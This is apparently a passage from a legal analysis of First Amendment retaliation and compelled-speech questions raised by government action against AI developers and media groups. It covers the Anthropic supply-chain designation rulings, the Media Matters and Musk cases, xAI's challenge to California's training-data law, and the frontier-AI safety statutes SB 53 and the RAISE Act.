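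The majority's conclusion that there was *no* causal connection is harder to defend, because Michael's memo listed Anthropic's conduct in the press as one reason its risk level rose. Volokh's long extract from the opinion does not address this. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that the court drew the department's reasons largely from an under secretary's memo, presumably the same one. Katsas could have accepted that the press coverage played a part and then asked whether the department would have excluded Anthropic for the refusal alone. The ultimatum would have been a good reason to say yes, but the government would have had to prove it.

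The burden of proof probably explains much of the disagreement. Both judges used a test in which the company must first connect the speech to the punishment. Lin found that speech was a substantial motivating factor and shifted the burden to the government. Katsas treated the refusal as the cause, so he did not shift the burden. A court that looks for a single cause of a decision with mixed motives will usually settle on the official reason, because it is nearly always one of the real reasons.

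### The same incidents, read with and without deference

Both courts discussed two incidents from before the break. In one of them, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025 that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Lin considered this a misunderstanding that Anthropic had worked quickly to fix, and noted that the military used a different version. Katsas counted the refusals of government requests as evidence that Claude might not do what the department needed.

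In the other incident, an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Lin noted that the government could not say whether the executive was worried about ethics, law or the model's performance, and that Amodei had told the department before the posts that the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit thought the doubt the episode left in officials' minds was what mattered.

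Each court's treatment of these incidents depended on how much it deferred to the government. The majority asked whether the department had enough support to perceive a risk, which requires little evidence in national security cases. Lin accepted that she owed the government deference, but she quoted the Supreme Court's warning that national security concerns do not justify "abdication of the judicial role." She wanted an articulable reason to expect sabotage and did not count lack of trust as one. If officials may exclude a company for being untrustworthy, and may treat public criticism as a sign of untrustworthiness, they can present almost any retaliation against a supplier as caution.

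Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer would not say yes or no.

Deference also suits some statutes better than others. Section 3252 requires an adversary, which gives a judge reason to ask whether the supplier is one. The 2018 law covers "any person," so a supplier with good intentions may qualify if it can manipulate the product. Under a law that broad, the secretary's reasons for distrust matter much less to whether he had the power to act.

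### Different measures, different motives

Lin also had more to judge than the D.C. Circuit, whose case concerned one exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Her case in San Francisco included a permanent ban at every federal agency and a ban on dealings with military contractors. Those wider measures are evidence of motive because the contract dispute does not explain them. In her March order, Lin gave the example of the National Endowment for the Arts using Claude to design a website. The agency had no use for a contract term about lethal weapons, so Anthropic's refusal to accept that term was no reason to ban Claude there.

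One could therefore accept much of both rulings. The refusal may well be why Anthropic lost its place in the Pentagon's supply chain, while anger at its public stance turned a lost contract into a campaign against the company. On the government-wide ban, Lin's account is much more convincing.

The two rulings still conflict over the Pentagon designations. Lin held that the designation under section 3252 was retaliatory, while Katsas found no retaliation behind the one under the 2018 law. Hegseth made both on the same day as part of the same campaign, so it is hard to see how his motives could have differed.

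### When a president's words should count

The D.C. Circuit's remark about rhetoric has support in legal scholarship. Katherine Shaw, a law professor who worked in the White House counsel's office under President Obama, wrote the main study of the subject, *Beyond the Bully Pulpit* (2017). She argued that courts should ordinarily not give legal effect to what presidents say in public. Much presidential speech is meant to persuade, rally supporters or tell a story about the country, not to state a considered legal position of the kind government lawyers work out before a president signs something. A judge who treats a rally speech as a legal position misunderstands its purpose.

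Two of the exceptions Shaw allowed are directly relevant to this case. Courts should consider a president's words when he clearly means them to have legal effect, and also when the law makes the government's purpose part of the test, since a judge who has to find a purpose can hardly ignore the president's own account of it.

Trump's post about Anthropic fits both exceptions. He wrote "I am directing," and agencies treated the post as an order, citing it as their authority when they cut off access. A retaliation claim also depends on motive. Katsas's remark is therefore a fair starting presumption, but it does not suit this kind of post or claim. His word "seldom" allows for exceptions, though he did not say when they apply. Shaw wrote about presidents, but Shaw's reasoning is at least as strong for Hegseth, whom Congress had authorized to make the designation.

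The government's best response is to cite *Trump v. Hawaii*, the travel ban case, but there the president's remarks were mostly separate from the order, and agencies had reviewed the policy first. In Anthropic's case, the agency review came after the announcement. The D.C. Circuit had before it a formal determination signed four days after the post, which a court could treat as a new decision. Lin refused to separate the designation from the post because the designation did not withdraw what Hegseth had already ordered.

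Treating the posts as evidence does not always help the challenger, however. A judge who has to take Hegseth's mention of "Silicon Valley ideology" seriously also has to take seriously his demand, in the same post, for access to Claude for every lawful purpose. Shaw's exceptions would admit the whole post, so a court would still have to decide whether the ideological complaint influenced the decision to exclude Anthropic.

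### The appeals

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's arguments that the panel's decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and Lin's ruling, and that the panel gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive." Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic also warned that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

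The petition's statutory argument brings Congress's own statements of purpose into the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, while legislators' statements about the 2018 law point to a different kind of threat. Even *O'Brien*, the draft-card case, permits courts to use legislators' words to interpret a statute. This argument would also be safer for Anthropic than one based on the posts, since a court could rule for the company without finding that a cabinet secretary acted in bad faith.

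The full court had not acted on the petition by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed earlier rulings for the executive branch. Until the full court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, despite Lin's judgment.

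The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026) reported on 2 April, but it did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. An appeal from the August judgment would let the Ninth Circuit consider the posts, the memo and the government-wide ban together. If it agreed with Lin on the retaliation claim and the D.C. Circuit left its own ruling in place, two appeals courts would have drawn opposite conclusions about why officials acted from the same officials' words, a kind of conflict the Supreme Court often takes up. If the D.C. Circuit instead reheard the case and adopted Henderson's view of the statute, it would not have to decide what the posts proved.

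## Investigations and lawsuits aimed at named companies

Trump and Hegseth used the government's power as a customer to punish Anthropic. Attorneys general and regulators have more ordinary powers, which also reach companies that sell nothing to the government. They can demand documents, open an investigation or sue under existing laws, and they often announce these actions in press releases that attack the company. A retaliation claim is harder to make in these cases because the company may have broken the law.

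### Criticism and threats

After a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, Maria Vullo, New York's insurance and banking regulator, urged the companies she supervised to reconsider doing business with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. The NRA sued her, alleging that she had also met privately with executives of the insurance market Lloyd's and told them she would be less interested in its violations if it stopped insuring gun groups.

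The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* recounts that the trial judge thought companies could have heard a "veiled threat" in the official's conduct, while the appeals court saw only permissible government speech. In 2024 the Supreme Court sided unanimously with the NRA. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that an official may forcefully criticize beliefs and try to persuade others, but may not "use the power of the State to punish or suppress disfavored expression" (quoted in JURIST's *SCOTUS unanimously backs NRA on First Amendment ruling*, 2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes this as a line between convincing and coercing.

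To decide whether an official was advocating or coercing, judges look at her tone, her power over the listener, whether the listener took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. A letter that would be advocacy from a senator can therefore be coercion from a regulator. Vullo's published letters were fairly mild, but the offer she allegedly made to Lloyd's in private made them look like threats.

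Vullo could also point to a real violation: the NRA had endorsed insurance policies that were illegal in New York, and the insurers admitted it and paid fines. Sotomayor answered that Vullo was free to enforce the insurance law, but that the policies' illegality did not excuse using her office to suppress the NRA's advocacy. Axios' *Supreme Court sides with NRA over First Amendment lawsuit* (2024) quotes her "critical takeaway" that officials may not wield their power "selectively" against speech.

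The Court was ruling on a complaint, so it assumed that the NRA's account of the meeting was true. The NRA won an important precedent, but in July 2025 the appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

### Texas investigates Media Matters

Vullo allegedly put pressure on the NRA's business partners, whereas Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton directly targeted a critic, Media Matters. On 16 November 2023 Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, reported that X was showing companies' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts and that Elon Musk had endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit." Stephen Miller, an adviser to Trump, noted on X that there were many conservative state attorneys general, and Missouri's, Andrew Bailey, replied that his team was looking into the matter.

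X sued Media Matters on 20 November. The same day, Paxton announced an investigation of the group under Texas's law against deceptive trade practices. His press release called it "a radical anti-free speech organization," and in an interview he urged other attorneys general to investigate it too. His office then demanded records from the group, including its sources of funding and its communications with X's advertisers.

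Media Matters sued in Washington, where a trial judge blocked the demand. The D.C. Circuit upheld that order in May 2025 in *Media Matters for America v. Paxton*, in an opinion by Judge Harry Edwards. The evidence of motive came largely from Paxton's own publicity. His press release showed that he had opened the investigation because of the article, described the group by its politics, and encouraged his colleagues to follow him.

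Paxton might have been able to defend the investigation on other grounds. His press release also said he was troubled by allegations that Media Matters had manipulated data, and Texas forbids disparaging a business with false statements of fact. But Edwards found the record "utterly devoid" of evidence that the group had set out to mislead anyone, and Paxton had not disputed in the trial court that his investigation was retaliatory. Because he did not dispute it, no judge had to weigh his hostile remarks against a competing explanation, which makes the case a weaker precedent on motive than it first appears.

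The harder question was whether Media Matters could sue. Like many such demands, Paxton's had no force until a court ordered compliance. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit had rejected Twitter's challenge to a similar demand, which Paxton issued after the company banned Trump, because Twitter's claims of chilled speech were too vague. Media Matters submitted detailed sworn statements of harm, including that its editors had declined to publish two articles by the reporter who wrote the original story and that other groups had limited their work with it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented in the Anthropic case, agreed with the result but would have counted only the lost cooperation from other groups. She thought a group that censors itself out of fear of an unenforced demand inflicts the harm on itself.

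### The Federal Trade Commission's demand

Ten days before the D.C. Circuit ruled against Paxton, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal antitrust and consumer protection law, sent Media Matters its own 16-page demand. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand in August 2025. She concluded that the case was "a straightforward First Amendment violation," according to *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, a page by the ACLU of D.C., which backed Media Matters.

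In *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the FTC asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the district judge's order, and on 23 October the court refused, 2–1. The majority relied on four kinds of evidence. The FTC's demand followed nearly two years of lawsuits and state investigations over one article, several of which courts had already blocked. The demand asked how Media Matters evaluates news sources and sought documents from its litigation with X, but omitted the legally required description of the suspected violation. Before becoming FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson had talked about investigating progressives. He had also hired three senior staff members who had attacked Media Matters by name, including one who had called it "scum of the earth."

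Ferguson's words were probably the weakest part of this evidence. The majority quoted a memo in which he sought the chairmanship, saying he would stand up to "the radical left" and investigate "advertiser boycotts." Judge Justin Walker's dissent quoted the memo more fully. In it, Ferguson cited his record of standing up to the left's "anti-business, anti-innovation agenda" and promised to investigate and prosecute "collusion" on boycotts. In a podcast interview at about the same time, he said that any advertiser may choose where to spend its money, but that competitors who agree to avoid a platform may be violating antitrust law. He did not mention Media Matters in either the memo or the interview.

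Walker argued that the public should want appointees to say what they will do in office and then do it. His main example was Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, who had repeatedly criticized Facebook by name before her FTC pursued an antitrust case against it. Walker's numbered list of her remarks runs for pages.

He is right that a regulator who publicly calls a company's conduct illegal has not shown a forbidden motive for suing over it. This matters for anyone who regulates AI companies. But the comparison with Facebook is imperfect, because Khan's FTC was challenging the company's acquisitions, which antitrust law plainly covers, whereas much of the demand to Media Matters concerned how it does its reporting. The remarks by Ferguson's staff are also hard to read as a complaint about collusion, although nobody had yet shown that those staff members helped write the demand.

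The FTC told the judges it had sent similar demands to 16 other organizations, which suggests that it was not simply pursuing one critic. The majority replied that the agency had not shown those demands were as broad. The FTC also didn't argue that it would have sent the demand whatever Media Matters had published, a defense available to the government under *Mt. Healthy*. The judges said this argument might still succeed later, and that Media Matters faced "daunting legal hurdles" to winning a final judgment.

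In April 2026 the FTC withdrew its demands to Media Matters and two other organizations that rate or track online misinformation, after settling what it called related antitrust claims against major advertisers (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others*, 2026). The settlement gives some support to Walker's view that there was a real antitrust inquiry, though an agency conducting a real inquiry can still pick one of its targets for a bad reason. According to Media Matters (2026), the FTC also agreed never to send it a substantially similar demand. The appeals judges had heard argument but had not ruled, so the finding of retaliation remained preliminary.

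### Musk's case against the SEC

In February 2026 Sooknanan, the judge who had blocked the FTC's demand, rejected a retaliation argument from Elon Musk. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, had sued him in January 2025, less than a week before Trump took office. Federal law required anyone who acquired more than 5 percent of a public company to disclose it within ten days. The SEC said that in 2022 Musk disclosed his stake in Twitter 11 days late, and in the meantime bought more than $500 million of shares from investors who didn't know he was buying. It wanted him to give up the $150 million he had allegedly saved.

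Musk called the delay inadvertent and accused the SEC of selective enforcement (Insurance Journal (2026)). To win with that defense, he had to show that the SEC had not enforced the law against people in a similar position and that it had chosen him because of his constitutionally protected speech. He had called the agency the "Shortseller Enrichment Commission" and said in a television interview that he did not respect it.

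Media Matters could quote what officials had said about it, while Musk's lawyers relied mostly on his own insults of the SEC, the agency's long history of investigating him, and the size of the sum it sought. Insulting a regulator is protected speech, but it does not show how the regulator reacted. If it did, any company could protect itself from a lawsuit by insulting the agency first.

The comparison with other investors did not help Musk much either. In September 2024, four months before it sued him, the SEC had charged 23 firms and individuals with reporting their holdings or trades late. His better complaint was about the remedy. His lawyers said the agency had never demanded repayment of this kind without alleging deliberate misconduct. Sooknanan replied that the $150 million matched what the SEC said he had gained. She wrote that he had not shown the agency had "singled out" anyone,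 according to *Trump ghosts Musk, won't back claims SEC lawsuit was political harassment* (Belanger, 2026).

She also thought it "especially implausible" that politics lay behind the case when Trump had appointed two of the three sitting commissioners. That is good reason to doubt that the SEC was continuing the lawsuit to punish Musk, but it does little to explain why a commission with a different membership had started it.

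In *SEC v. Musk*, Ervine (2026) notes that the judge found the evidence of selective enforcement insufficient only for now. Musk could have raised the claim again with more evidence, but he settled. In July, Judge Sooknanan approved a settlement under which his trust would pay $1.5 million, 1 percent of what the SEC first demanded. Fortune (2026) reported that she approved it despite "serious misgivings" about the terms, which the SEC admitted were unprecedented.

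### Why Media Matters won and Musk lost

The same judge decided both cases within six months, so her view of retaliation claims is unlikely to explain the difference. The hostile statements and the strength of the government's case each explain part of it.

The SEC could point to a deadline and a filing date. Musk argued that "ten days" might have meant business days, but he was still a week late by that count. The FTC had only a suspicion about Media Matters, and at first it did not say what it was. When a violation is as easy to check as a late filing, a judge has an ordinary explanation for the lawsuit and needs strong evidence to look for another. Under *Vullo*, a real violation does not by itself defeat the company's challenge, but the company usually needs more evidence than officials' angry words.

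In *Hartman v. Moore* (2006), a businessman who had lobbied against the Postal Service's policies claimed that postal inspectors had him prosecuted in retaliation. The Supreme Court held that he had to prove there was no probable cause for the charges. It reasoned that the prosecutor who brings a case is usually not the official with the grudge, so a judge needs some evidence that the grudge led to the charge. The Court has not decided whether the same rule applies to a regulator's civil suit.

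The stage of the case also mattered. Media Matters sued first and sought an injunction, so it could present sworn statements, and the appeals judges deferred to Sooknanan's reading of the facts. Musk was the defendant, and on his motion to dismiss, the judge had to assume that the SEC's allegations were true. Musk's theory about the agency's motives depended on facts outside the complaint. Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit, where the judges had no trial court findings to defer to and deferred to the Pentagon instead.

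### Missouri's letters about chatbots

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, the Missouri attorney general who had also taken action against Media Matters, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Several chatbots had put Donald Trump last when a user asked them to rank the past five presidents on antisemitism. Bailey called such answers misleading, asked for internal records on how the companies shape their chatbots' responses, and suggested that the companies might have violated Missouri's consumer protection law. Microsoft's chatbot had reportedly declined to rank the presidents. Bailey left office that September for a senior post at the FBI, so any follow-up fell to his successor, Catherine Hanaway.

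A company challenging these letters would have much of the evidence that Media Matters had. Bailey complained about an opinion and named the politician he thought it had wronged. In August 2024, a federal judge had already blocked his demand to Media Matters, finding that he had probably targeted the group because of its speech and not for legitimate law enforcement. The D.C. Circuit later counted that episode as part of the pattern behind the FTC's demand.

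Missouri would have trouble proving a legal violation. A state can punish a company for false claims about its product, and if one of the four companies had promised a neutral chatbot while secretly tuning it to favor one party, the state would have a case. But a ranking of presidents on antisemitism is a judgment, and no one can check it against a record the way the SEC checked Musk's filing date. If Bailey's aim was a more favorable ranking for Trump, *Moody v. NetChoice* probably bars the state from pursuing it.

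The more likely obstacle is that a letter alone may not harm a company enough for it to sue. A large developer can refuse to answer and wait, and it would struggle to show the kind of damage that Media Matters documented unless its engineers had begun changing the chatbot's answers to satisfy the state. The law on this point has moved in the companies' favor. In the spring of 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for an anti-abortion pregnancy center fighting a subpoena from New Jersey's attorney general. Media Matters argued that the decision supported a judge's power to block such a demand before an agency tries to enforce it (Dreid, 2026, *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win*).

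### The state suits against OpenAI

California and other states sued OpenAI in October and November 2026. Like Musk, the company is a defendant, so it would have to raise any argument about officials' motives as a defense.

OpenAI would need statements connecting a lawsuit to its protected speech, such as its lobbying against a state's AI bill or its executives' political opinions. Harsh language about its products would not be enough, because an attorney general who calls a chatbot dangerous in a press release is describing the conduct she is suing over, as Khan did with Facebook. Evidence that a state had ignored the same conduct by a rival would help more, but the rival would have to be closely comparable. Chatbots differ in their safeguards and number of users, which gives a state lawful reasons to sue the largest company first.

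Each state would also be responsible only for its own officials' statements. One attorney general's hostile remark is weak evidence of why another sued, unless there is some sign that they were acting together, as there was with Miller's post about Media Matters.

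## Transparency and safety laws for AI developers

Paxton and Bailey made many public statements that their targets could quote. The sponsors of laws that make AI developers disclose how they build and test their models have been more careful about what they say in public. When xAI challenged one of these laws, it had to rely on a legislative staff report for evidence of motive.

### xAI and California's training data law

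California's AB 2013, which Newsom signed in September 2024, requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of its training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including who owns the data, whether it contains copyrighted work or personal information, and how the developer cleaned it. The law covers developers of every size but exempts systems that only provide security or fly aircraft, and systems built for national security that only federal agencies can use.

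xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the first summaries were due. It claimed that the law was vague and took its trade secrets without compensation. It also claimed viewpoint discrimination, which required some evidence of purpose. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes the Senate's floor analysis, a summary that staff write for members before a vote. The company took two phrases from it: that the law would help "identify and mitigate biases," and that it would expose "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases." A model learns its opinions from its training data, so xAI argued that California was trying to change what Grok says.

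Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) prints long extracts from his order. Bernal traced the second phrase to the California Labor Federation, which had written in support of the bill, and noted that it did not appear in the statute or in any legislator's statement. He thought the law was meant to give people the information they need to choose between AI models. Someone who wants medical advice, for example, may want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. He accepted that some people would use the summaries to avoid models whose sources looked politically slanted, and thought they were entitled to do so.

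The other phrase is harder for the state to disown because committee staff also use it in their own words in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024). But the same sentence also mentions hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), privacy and copyright, which have nothing to do with politics. The union's complaint wasn't obviously about politics either, because its letter discussed software that makes hiring decisions and evaluates employees' performance.

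The same committee report quotes the bill's author, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, who said consumers could use the summaries to "compare competing systems and services." The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) had given a similar reason in April of that year, that Californians could not make informed decisions when they bought AI products. Bernal therefore credited a purpose that had been presented to legislators before they voted. xAI relied on *Sorrell*, but in that case Vermont's legislature had enacted the damaging words as findings, whereas legislators do not vote on a floor analysis.

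xAI also treated the exemptions as evidence, arguing that California considered training data for military models important enough to keep secret and data for creative-writing models less so. This is a weak argument, because the exemptions depend on what a system is for, and publishing details of a security system could help attackers.

### A neutral purpose that may be too modest

Bernal applied the *Central Hudson* (1980) test, a form of intermediate scrutiny for commercial speech that requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary. He thought the summaries were probably factual and uncontroversial enough for the lenient *Zauderer* test, but he did not use it because the Supreme Court has rarely applied it outside misleading advertising.

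Under this test, a neutral purpose can still be too weak. Bernal noted that "consumer curiosity" alone does not usually count as a substantial interest, and said the litigation might show whether California wanted more than transparency for its own sake. He found "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but a preliminary injunction requires a likelihood of success. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals."

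California is therefore in an awkward position, because a court may think the safe purpose of informing consumers is trivial, while challengers could call the weightier purpose of reducing bias ideological. The state also can't simply choose a better reason later. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the Supreme Court said that judges applying *Central Hudson* may not replace the interests a state has put forward with others they come up with themselves. On appeal, xAI argues that curiosity was the only interest California asserted in the trial court, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports the state's response that giving the public this information is itself an important interest.

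The case is before the Ninth Circuit as *x.AI LLC v. Bonta*. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which introduces the institute's brief supporting the state, argues for a relaxed test whenever a law helps accurate information about a product reach the public. xAI's opponents fear that a broad ruling for the company would threaten other AI laws, and Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But a lawyer on the state's side told Transformer that he expected California to win. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that xAI asked again on 18 November for a reversal and that the court had published no decision ten days later.

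### The veto and the second attempt

AB 2013 requires developers to disclose information about their training data. The laws most directly concerned with AI safety apply only to the largest developers and address what a finished model might do.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, written by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. In the findings, legislators warned that AI could help people create weapons of mass destruction. Developers would have had to test their models, be able to shut them down, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm. The Hill called the bill much stricter than the law that followed.

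Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. Wiener called the veto a setback for people who believed in "oversight of massive corporations." The governor then asked a group of academics and policy experts for a report on how to regulate the most advanced AI, and Wiener revised his next bill to match the report more closely, according to Tech Policy Press.

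Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It opens with sixteen findings, according to AGORA's copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Legislators cited the expert report and said there was "concern" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks through hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They also found that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them reported enough.

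The law has two tiers:

- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. It must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.
- A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting its affiliates. It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarize its risk assessments, and confidentially tell the state about dangers from models it uses internally.

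Neither tier of developer needs permission to release a model. A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, whereas AB 2013 does not expressly allow such redactions.

California officials made few public statements that could weaken the state's defense of SB 53 in court. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) described the law as a matter of safety, accountability and innovation. In *What They Are Saying*, a press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener in the weeks before the signing, the senator named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had promised to test their models. He said SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field. His remarks were less critical of the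 industry than those of Texas legislators.

### New York and the word "oligarchs"

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power and barred them from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and in early 2026 they replaced most of it with terms close to those of California's law. The revised Act covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue, requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

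Hochul announced the signing as a "unified benchmark" with California. Her press release also quoted the sponsors. State Senator Andrew Gounardes said that "big tech oligarchs" were happy to put profits ahead of safety. Assemblymember Alex Bores said that New York had defeated attempts to stop the bill by "AI oligarchs" and by Trump and his donors.

Florida's lieutenant governor had used almost the same phrase in 2021, but she was complaining about the companies' politics, while Gounardes was complaining about their profits. That difference matters a great deal in a First Amendment case. The government may regulate a company because it dislikes the company's business practices, and most regulation starts that way, but it may not burden a company because it dislikes the company's opinions. Courts would also give the sponsors' remarks little weight because the remarks came six months after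 the vote.

Bores's remark is slightly more useful to a challenger, because lobbying against a bill is protected speech and he was boasting of having beaten the lobbyists. In November 2025, a political committee funded partly by AI investors had announced that it would spend money against his campaign for Congress. A company might try to argue that the Act punishes it for its political activity, but the legislature passed the stricter version before that committee existed, and the later amendments made the Act easier on developers, which would be unlikely if the aim were retaliation.

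No company appears to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act as of early December 2026. In its brief against AB 2013, xAI cites its own safety framework, which is dated 30 December 2025, the day after xAI sued and two days before SB 53 took effect.

### Laws that cover only the largest companies

A challenger would probably focus more on the thresholds than on officials' statements, and the Supreme Court has closely examined such thresholds when the regulated business is speech. In 1934 Louisiana taxed the advertising income of newspapers that sold more than 20,000 copies a week. Nearly all of the thirteen papers that qualified had opposed Senator Huey Long. Long and the governor had sent legislators a circular describing the measure as a tax on lying, at two cents a lie. In *Grosjean v. American Press* (1936), the Court struck down the tax as a "deliberate and calculated device" to limit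 the papers' circulation, without mentioning the circular.

Evidence of hostile purpose, like Long's circular, turned out not to be essential. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Court struck down a tax on ink and paper that exempted the first $100,000 worth, so only a handful of the state's papers paid anything. Nobody had shown that Minnesota was hostile to those papers, but a law that singled out a few large publishers looked too much like a way to control them, whatever its purpose.

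States can distinguish both cases. The need for revenue did not justify Louisiana and Minnesota taxing only the big papers. The most capable AI models, however, have generally needed the most computing power to train, so a computing threshold is at least a rough measure of danger. In the TikTok case, the Court accepted the app's scale as part of the special characteristic that justified treating it differently. SB 53 also names no company and imposes nothing that resembles a historical punishment, so a bill of attainder claim would fail.

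Newsom's veto message is the best evidence against SB 53's thresholds. A year before he signed the Act, he told legislators that computing power and cost were the wrong measures, and a challenger could quote him to show that the line between covered and exempt companies has little to do with risk. The legislature seems to have anticipated this. It conceded in the Act's findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law. The Act also requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to the definitions every year. This is probably enough under intermediate scrutiny, which lets a legislature deal with one part of a problem first, but it might not be under strict scrutiny.

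The revenue threshold is harder to defend on grounds of danger, because a model is no safer when its developer earns little money. The findings give a different reason for it, which is that the legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. The lower tier also makes the threshold easier to defend, because a developer with little revenue but a very powerful model must still report its safety incidents.

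A rival could claim instead that SB 53 favors Anthropic. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while Meta and OpenAI were among its loudest opponents, according to Government Technology. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. But SB 53 binds Anthropic too, and a legislator does not penalize one company's opinions by taking advice from another.

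### When a report requires an opinion

Officials' statements of purpose may pose less legal risk to SB 53 and RAISE than the content of the reports these laws require. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) cites a 2024 Ninth Circuit ruling against a California law that made online services report how their products might harm children. The judges applied strict scrutiny because the law made businesses "opine" on the risk. The same court has blocked required warnings about chemicals suspected of causing cancer because scientists disagreed about the danger.

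Scientists disagree about catastrophic AI risk as well. Under SB 53, a developer that considers loss of control a fantasy must still publish how it decides whether its models are capable of it. The law's findings could hurt the state, because a challenger would quote them to show that California had taken a side in the debate and was making companies discuss its fears. They could also help, because the legislature wrote only that there "is concern" about these risks. The law also lets each developer define its own thresholds and describe its own approach. Judge Robinson, writing about New York's hateful conduct law in *Volokh*, thought a state could safely require a company to publish whatever policy it had. SB 53 requires somewhat more, since the state chooses the topics and defines catastrophic risk.

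Wiener's point about voluntary commitments helps the state here, because companies that had already written about these dangers can't easily claim that it forced the subject on them. The point helps less in defending the rule that a developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a chief executive says in an interview that fears of rogue AI are nonsense, and the attorney general investigates. The law protects reasonable statements made in good faith, but the executive would have a fair retaliation claim if the attorney general had publicly called the company's leaders reckless deniers.

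### Federal bills and approval before release

Congress is considering both disclosure and much stronger measures. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a bipartisan House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, that would have the FTC set rules for disclosing training data. In December 2026, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compared three stronger proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.

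A company can challenge a disclosure rule by arguing that the state is forcing it to speak, or an approval rule by arguing that the government is stopping it from speaking until an official agrees. Courts call the latter a prior restraint and distrust it more than almost any other restriction on speech. The prior restraint claim depends on whether releasing a model is speech. The closest precedents concern encryption software, which the government once treated as a weapon that nobody could export without a license. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that the licensing requirement was a prior restraint because officials had too much discretion, although the court later withdrew the opinion. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is protected speech, but thought the government could regulate what the code does under the test from *O'Brien*.

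In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio city's permit system for newspaper boxes without requiring the publisher to prove that the mayor disliked its newspaper. The mayor's power to refuse permits for almost any reason was enough, because a censor with so much discretion can hide his motive. An AI licensing law with vague criteria would have the same defect even if its sponsors' public statements about safety were all sensible.

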